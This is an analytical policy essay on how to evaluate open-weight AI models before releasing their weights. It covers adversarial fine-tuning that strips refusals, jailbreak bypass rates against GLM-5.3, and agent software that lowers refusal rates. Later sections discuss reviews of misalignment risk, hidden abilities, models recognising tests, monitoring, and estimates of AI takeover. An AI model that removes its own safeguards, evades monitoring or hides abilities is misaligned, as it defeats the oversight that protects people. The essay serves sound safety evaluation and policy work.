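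OpenAI favors basing regulation on capability. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called in September for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in the United States, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI's earlier blueprint would build on the three state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, so that it could enforce the rules. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

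Lehane wants the requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, and says they should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. He is right that those models would be unaffected if the capability threshold were set high enough. But he also expects open models to get closer to today's frontier and become widely available. If one of them crosses the threshold, a rule based on capability has to cover it like any other model, and its developer will have to show what anyone who obtains the weights could do with them, including by retraining them.

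## Producing evaluation evidence for a model anyone can modify

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, scored about zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and gave it extra practice in biology. The copy beat the company's estimate of about 20 percent for human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results. The first score shows only how the unmodified model behaves, and an attacker who has the weights has no reason to leave the model unmodified.

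Developers of open models used to publish little evaluation evidence except how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues note that Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came with such measurements. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that thousands of text models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation. They argue that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning.

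In such a test, usually called adversarial fine-tuning, testers train a copy of the model as an attacker might, then measure what the copy can do.

### From threat model to report

Adversarial fine-tuning is one step in a longer programme. A developer preparing an open release needs to:

1. decide which attackers and harms it is worried about, and what result would count as alarming;
2. measure what the model can do in the dangerous fields, with the tools an attacker would give it;
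3. repeat the measurements on copies with the refusals removed and, if the assumed attacker could manage it, with further training in the field;
4. let outsiders test the model with their own methods before release;
5. run the same tests on models that people can already use;
6. report the methods, results and known gaps to whoever decides on the release.

Comparing a model's score with those of existing models gives an estimate of marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what people can already do. Without this comparison, a high score could reflect either a new danger or one that already exists online.

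The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through most of these steps. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers examined every release candidate by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, the last chosen as a low-resource language with a different alphabet. For malicious uses, they also tested "abliterated" copies, whose refusals they had removed, to check that the dangerous abilities were absent rather than hidden. Three outside bodies got early access: the company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking, the government's Spiez Laboratory tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. The people deciding on the release then received the full report and a recommendation from the head of safety and security.

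### Who the attacker is

Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker they are worried about by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several tiers, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Developers would fill in the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer who gets a worrying result can decide afterwards that it only applies to an unlikely attacker.

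In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends heavily on the attacker's profile. A well-funded team searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers may be able to, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably can't, since each failed attempt is another chance to get caught.

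In biology, by contrast, a model that explains standard laboratory technique may help a novice a great deal and add almost nothing to a state programme with its own virologists. Testing whether a model would help the state programme is harder, because the testers need to know what its specialists still find difficult. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive tests in early 2026, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

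Tests also differ in the kind of attacker they represent. Automated question sets measure what a model knows, without a user. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model, which shows what a skilled user could obtain. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the model than without it, and comes closest to representing a novice attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the largest such trials, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans and 67 experts graded them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers fixed their criteria before collecting any data. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial measured only planning, which may be the easier part of an attack.

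After the developer added safeguards, a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is reassuring if the model is hosted, but it is weak evidence of safety if the weights are released, because anyone can then modify the model.

Profiles for open-weight models need to account for the spread of modified copies. In the worst case for novice misuse, a skilled person modifies the model and an unskilled person uses the modified copy.

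### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study fits that pattern. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. However, OpenAI was testing for a biological danger involving novices, since its safety policy rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

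The testers worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0 percent without hurting its performance on general science questions. They also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, by training it with a web browser, and in hacking, by training it with a command line. OpenAI published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the modified weights.

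In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. OpenAI chose o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned model was generally stronger than the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, though often only slightly. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, and its lead over all three on questions about biological threats was within the noise. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training for that skill. On four more biology tests that the nonprofit SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the fine-tuned model on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

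The gains in hacking were much smaller. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, and every model scored 0 percent unless it got hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. Other ways of improving the model's performance, such as having it choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

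Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because they did not fine-tune the competitors. Their estimate of the most gpt-oss could do may be too low, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and OpenAI did not try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although SecureBio's involvement adds some credibility.

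By March 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Other developers adopted the method, but OpenAI's results soon became outdated. In the summer of 2025 none of the models OpenAI tested could get through a simulated network without hints. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated exploits on its own, and by September an open-weight model had strong capabilities of the same kind. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

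### Inkling and its four outside testers

The American company Thinking Machines used a broader set of tests for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal evaluations, outside testing and a fine-tuning study. The company mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input, or the ease of customising the models, might make a harmful ability easier to use even if the ability was not new.

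The internal evaluations had three tracks. The first covered CBRN weapons and hacking, and tested both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of ordinary misuse, including misuse through software tools operated by the model. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio, which can reveal whether a model refuses anything suspicious. On all three tracks, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

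Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour. Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open models, and those that tested safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

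For the fine-tuning study, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the CBRN and hacking tests on them. The variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

The outside testing is better than OpenAI's in that it covers far more kinds of harm. The fine-tuning study appears narrower. The company describes training the variants to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. It is therefore unclear what capabilities a well-funded attacker could add. The company also reports its findings without scores, so readers can't tell whether "comparable" means one point ahead of the best open model or ten points behind it. A government reviewer would need the scores and the names of the models compared.

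Thinking Machines describes both models as below the frontier and expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier. For stronger models, it proposes widening access in stages.

### GLM-5.2, tested after release

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It had published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, and reported no results of its own on hacking ability or safeguards. (Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI came out in November.) Outsiders therefore produced most of the public evidence about the model's dangers, when anyone could already download it.

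CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, outside Z.ai's control. It rated the model's general ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how powerful an attack a model can build from real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

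In CAISI's tests, the model's refusals depended heavily on how the request was framed. It refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for bypassing refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did. However, the security company Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long, multi-step attacks, although it often completed the early stages.

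The nonprofit SaferAI also found no refusals on the hacking and dual-use biology tasks it set, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Those refusals are reassuring about Claude's safeguards, but they make capabilities harder to compare because they don't show what the model could have done. CAISI partly addressed this problem by testing the closed models' capabilities with their outer filters switched off.

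CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, so none of these tests measured the worst case. CAISI says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Removing the refusals may make little difference on the exploit tasks, which the model never refused, but it could matter more for biology, where the model refused some requests.

Z.ai was more careful with the next version, GLM-5.3. In August it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, and the resulting safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report bypassing them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked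 on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic is a competitor, and it compared weights that anyone can modify with a service it controls. The more worrying finding for open weights is that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits autonomously.

### Making dangerous knowledge harder to restore

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data remains the leading way to make a model withstand adversarial fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, which made up less than a tenth of the total. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document. In the last phase of training, the gentler filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and restore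 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

Models trained on data with the targeted biology filtered out did no better than chance on fill-in-the-answer questions about it, and their other abilities did not suffer. They then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about that biology, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training.

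Two newer papers test how far this protection goes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second defence to filtering. After every 50 ordinary steps throughout training, the researchers took one step that made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

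| Work | Largest model | Defence | Fine-tuning in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Filtering | Restored performance for $47 to $79 of chip time |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering alone | Restored performance with 0.10 million tokens |
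| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering and suppression | Restored performance with 2.09 million tokens |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each group measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical text, an ability that probably recovers sooner. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after much more fine-tuning.

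The improvements are large relative to earlier defences but small relative to an attacker's resources. O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion they trained the model on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. By the 6ND formula, restoring their own largest model took at most 0.4 percent of its training compute. The twentyfold gain from suppression also looks small in absolute terms. At the chip speed the European Commission assumes, it lengthens the attack from about one second to about 26 seconds on a single H100, though the model was very small.

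The attacker OpenAI imagines has a budget in the millions and could easily afford any of these sums. Less capable attackers face bigger obstacles than money. Maiwald and colleagues point out that suitable data may not always be available and that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a model. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who would struggle to collect the missing material, and does little to stop a state laboratory that already has it.

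Suppression may work better in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi found that, compared with filtering alone, it multiplied the fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge by 3 in their smallest model and by 20 in their largest. A popular method of removing knowledge after training multiplied it by about 1.4 at every size. Recovery was also harder in larger protein models. But frontier models are hundreds of times larger than any of these, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

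Filtering can also fail. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on roughly half as much material from several biology datasets as it had used for o4-mini, and found no clear effect when it compared the two models. Casper and colleagues think success depends on what the developer removes. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work, while narrower topics and general tendencies such as toxicity have proved harder to filter out. They regard it as an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. This gap is serious because hacking is the capability of open models that has recently worried evaluators most.

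Maiwald and colleagues describe a different approach that some researchers are trying. During training, these researchers concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can cut out before release. The developer would then have a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

### What changes after the test

Even a careful test can use only the tools and methods of its time, but the weights remain available for years. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, such as by a search tool. An extra safeguard helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with search. A developer can test a model with today's search tools, as OpenAI did, but not with tools built later.

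Software built around a model can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside programs for scientific research. GPT-5.2 refused 98.7 percent of direct harmful requests on its own, but only 18.7 percent inside a program called DrugAgent. Other programs had much smaller effects. STELLA, for example, lowered the rate only to 95.3 percent. These are closed models, so their providers can respond to such a discovery. Better software can also make a model more capable. Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which later software might partly correct.

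Attackers can also combine models. Wallace and colleagues mention that an attacker could split a harmful request into parts that each look safe. A strong closed model might handle the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and a weaker open model without refusals could do the rest. Testing either model alone would miss this. Testing every combination is impossible, and some of the models that could be combined don't exist yet.

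Fine-tuning also gets cheaper over time. Maiwald and colleagues' price of $47 to $79 is based on $4 per hour for an H100 and an ordinary training method. Cheaper chips, better methods or a ready-made dataset posted online would lower it. A safeguard that is too expensive for a small group to remove at release may be affordable to remove two years later, so an estimate of the removal cost needs a date and a list of assumptions.

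Developers can allow for some of this by leaving a margin between the test result and the level that would worry them. The tests offer a rough guide to how large that margin should be. OpenAI's extra methods for hacking added at most four points, which was some evidence that simple tricks would not make the model much better at it. If the same effort had added thirty points, there would have been reason to expect further gains from attackers with more time. Developers and governments can also retest old weights as methods improve. A bad result would come too late to stop the release, but it could still help defenders see what to prepare for.

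## Judging whether the evidence is enough

After the tests are finished, somebody has to decide whether the results justify a release that nobody can undo. Developers who publish weights usually argue that the new model adds little to what people can already do, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did for Inkling. This can be a good argument, but its strength depends on what the developer compares the model with.

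### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms, where an expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both terms are forecasts. The second has to allow for other models that people would soon get anyway and what defenders would do in the meantime. The difference can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

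The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of how much risk a new model adds. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 percent of novices can write a workable attack plan with a search engine, 12 percent with the best existing open model, 15 percent with the new model and 20 percent with a closed model whose safeguards are switched off. The new model then adds ten percentage points over the search engine and three over the open model, but appears to add no risk compared with the closed model. The open model is the right baseline if novices can actually obtain and run it. The closed model is a poor baseline because the public cannot switch off its safeguards.

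Lawmakers also have to choose a baseline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, excludes information from "catastrophic risk" if people can already find it in similar form in "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. However, the same definition counts help with building weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". The drafters did not say whether help from a model that anyone can download for free counts as publicly available, though a developer's lawyers would surely argue that it does.

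The exclusion matters because of the baseline ratchet. Every published model joins the baseline for the next one, so total expected harm can keep rising even when each release adds little. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 5 units of expected harm to that from models already published. Ten releases that add 4 units each would all pass, and together they would add 40.

A worse version of this problem involves large steps. Suppose two developers are each about to publish a model that would, on its own, add 100 units of harm, and each knows about the other. Either can truthfully say that its own release makes almost no difference, since the other model is coming anyway. Both publish, and the world is 100 units worse off.

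One remedy is to freeze the baseline at some date and measure every later model against it. In the example with ten releases, the second would then break the limit. But a frozen baseline would also block a latecomer whose model adds nothing to what everyone can already download, which would deprive users of the model without protecting anyone. It seems better to keep the moving baseline for decisions about single models and track the total risk separately, so that governments can see when the series as a whole has become dangerous and spend on defences accordingly. Anthropic's safety policy does something like this for its own models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company aims to report a model's absolute risk even when competitors' models mean that it adds little, but nobody has the job of adding up the total across developers.

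### How far open models trail closed ones

A release often changes when a capability becomes freely available rather than whether it does. Suppose free access to some hacking ability causes 10 units of expected harm a month, and another developer would publish an equally able model in five months. Releasing now adds about 50 units, however long the weights stay online, because attackers would have had the ability after five months anyway. Estimating the marginal risk of a release therefore requires estimating how soon an equally able model would be published without it.

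In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for more than ten years in the field. Each model also made ten attempts to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

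| Open model | Level on narrow tasks | Level on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The figures for the narrow tasks are more reliable than those for the simulated networks, because AISI has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls on one lacks hacking skill or loses track during a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. These findings apply only to hacking, and the lag in biology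 could be quite different.

AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. There is now some evidence that they would, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own within about five months of Mythos Preview.

Attacks using open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, which matters a lot when a model fails most of the time.

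A shorter lag strengthens the developer's argument for release, because an equivalent model would have arrived soon anyway and each release therefore adds less marginal risk. But it also shortens the defenders' window that Greg Brockman describes, which AISI calls preparation time. A regulator who looked only at marginal risk would miss that loss.

### How little a clean result proves

David Krueger's remark that tests can show danger but not safety has a simple statistical side. Suppose a model tries an attack 60 times and fails every time, and call its true chance of success on each attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

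(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.049

After 60 failed attempts in a row, testers still can't rule out a success rate of nearly one in twenty at 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.) That would be a fine result if an attacker could try only once, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
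|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Each model got ten runs on the simulated networks, which is normal for tests this long. If no run reaches the end, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 26 percent.

Even these bounds are optimistic, since they assume independent attempts. Ten attempts at each of six tasks make 60 attempts, but a model that can't do a task will fail all ten, and the last nine failures add very little evidence. If only the tasks count as independent observations, the testers have six observations and the bound is 39 percent. The formula also applies only to the tasks, tools and prompts that the testers used.

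A clean result is still evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the testers thought danger was beforehand and how often their tests would catch a dangerous model. Suppose they put the chance that the model was dangerous at 10 percent, and their tests catch four in five dangerous models and never flag a safe one. After a clean result, the chance of danger is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 percent. If the tests catch only one in five, it is still about 8 percent. Developers almost never publish an estimate of how often their tests would miss a dangerous model, although they could get one by planting a known ability in a test model and seeing whether the evaluators find it.

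### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers have started to check whether this kind of evidence supports the conclusions companies draw from it. The most detailed public case concerns closed models and the risk that one could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer never intended. Researchers call this misalignment, and it is a separate danger from misuse.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its argument on this with eight main claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned. Anthropic also lists weak points. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their abilities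 might change suddenly as they get larger.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

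The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. METR's other reviews reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was "very low". In November, with extensive access to non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

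A company that keeps a model's weights can accept a conclusion that is probably right but poorly supported, because it can keep watching the model and change its mind. Publishing the weights removes that option, so the same evidence ought to count for less. Publication also removes part of the argument, because Anthropic's claims about monitoring and controls would not apply to a model running on other people's computers. METR was persuaded by the model's limited ability, and that reason would still hold after publication, but only until someone made the model more capable.

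### What waiting is worth

If the evidence falls short, the developer can delay releasing the weights and collect more. In principle, the developer can calculate whether the delay is worthwhile.

Suppose a three-month hold on releasing a model's weights would sacrifice 30 units of benefit, through research that doesn't happen and products that come late. The hold also has a 2 percent chance of averting a harm of 5,000 units, perhaps because testers find a dangerous ability and the developer cancels the release, or because defenders finish fixing the flaws the model would have exploited. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 units, well above the 30 units lost, so the hold is worthwhile.

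Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone else publishes an equivalent model during those three months. In those cases the harm happens anyway, so the hold is worth only 100 × 0.2 = 20. It still costs 30, so the developer should publish. In general, a hold pays if

p × H × (1 − q) > C

where p is the chance that it would avert the harm if nobody else published an equivalent, H is the size of the harm, q is the chance that somebody does, and C is the cost of waiting. With these numbers the hold stops paying when q reaches 70 percent.

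A developer can roughly estimate q from the lag between open and closed models. If its model only matches the best open models, equivalents already exist, so q is close to 1 and waiting achieves nothing. If it matches the best closed models, AISI's figures suggest that the next open model as good at hacking is probably four to seven months away. In that case q over three months might be 20 percent, and the hold would be worth 80. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a release would bring open models level with the best closed ones, which is also the kind of release that advocates of openness want most.

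The industry is partly responsible for the developer's dilemma. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, and each is fairly sure that the other will publish. Each puts q at 80 percent, so neither waits. If both waited and no third model appeared, the combined cost would be 60 and the benefit would be 100. A testing law or an agreement between developers can change the answer by lowering q, but only if it covers everyone who is close to publishing. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, made the same point about countries, arguing that if others able to build such models don't restrict them, the risks persist whatever the United States does.

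Reducing the losses from waiting also makes a hold easier to justify. NTIA described staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and watches for problems at each one. If customers can use the model online during the hold, the loss from waiting might fall from 30 to 10, and a hold with a benefit of 20 would be justified even with a rival release on the way. Researchers who need the weights themselves would still have to wait.

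The calculation's main weakness is that its inputs are uncertain. With q at 80 percent, the answer changes if the 2 percent is really slightly more than 3 percent, and no existing test can distinguish between those figures. Two careful people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether to publish the weights, and the decision then depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

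### Who has to prove what

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce by less burdensome means. To judge a risk unacceptable, they should weigh proven risks against benefits and require evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. The commentary gives three main reasons. First, much of the alarm rests on speculative projections. Second, safeguards inside the model are only one layer of protection, since DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, banks can block payments and software companies can fix flaws. Third, vague rules hurt open developers most, because a company can comply with almost any rule if it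 keeps its weights but not once it has published them.

On that view, getting this wrong leads to "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential technology from a handful of companies. This is a real harm that laboratory tests never measure.

The commentary's August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is now out of date, though. A year later, an open model could build working exploits by itself. This shows how quickly the evidence can change after a government has settled on a default, but it doesn't refute a default of permission, which was always supposed to give way to evidence. The AI Frontiers commentary also narrows the dispute considerably by conceding that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with CAISI or AISI, and document why they decided to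 publish.

The most useful numbers for the other side come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who does not quite belong to it. In his 2025 forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-safeguarded closed models had the ability. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a catastrophe. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give an expected toll of 30,000, so an expected toll of 100,000 would require an increase of roughly 0.3 points or some chance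 of much worse pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year equal a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since they would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 percent compared with offering the same model in closed form. A commenter compared the deaths with those from epidemics and pandemics, which would kill about 2.4 million people a year at today's population if they continued at their average rate since 1900. The models would add about 4 percent to that total.

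Greenblatt nonetheless believes the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the deaths. He thinks there is roughly a 30 percent chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans, and that open weights reduce this risk by helping outside safety research and giving the public a clearer idea of what AI can do. He still won't campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he says a company making this choice alone would be acting aggressively. The case for release would weaken if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, since much of the benefit would then be available without the deaths. He would expect open release to be harmful if models could substantially speed up AI research, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

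Readers who put the risk of takeover far below 30 percent can't use his main argument against withholding the weights. If they accept his other figures, those figures support withholding them.

The deepest disagreement is over how to treat an uncertain estimate. AI Frontiers treats confidence as a separate requirement, which a figure like 100,000 deaths would not meet. But an expected-value calculation already includes uncertainty, since an even chance of 200,000 deaths or none comes to 100,000. Requiring confidence as well discounts the estimate twice for the same doubt. There is some case for doing so anyway, because anyone can produce a frightening guess, and a government that acts on guesses will restrict a lot of harmless technology. That case is much weaker for weights than for most products, because a release is irreversible.

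A sensible compromise would require the developer, who has the model and can test it, to produce the evidence, and require the government to justify any ban. Above some level of measured danger, the developer should also have to justify release. A developer whose model clearly helps amateurs with biological weapons, for example, would have to show why publishing it is worth the risk. American courts might not allow this shift. Some commenters on NTIA's report argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. If judges agreed, the government would have to justify any restriction, regardless of the policy. Other lawyers dispute that such a general right exists.

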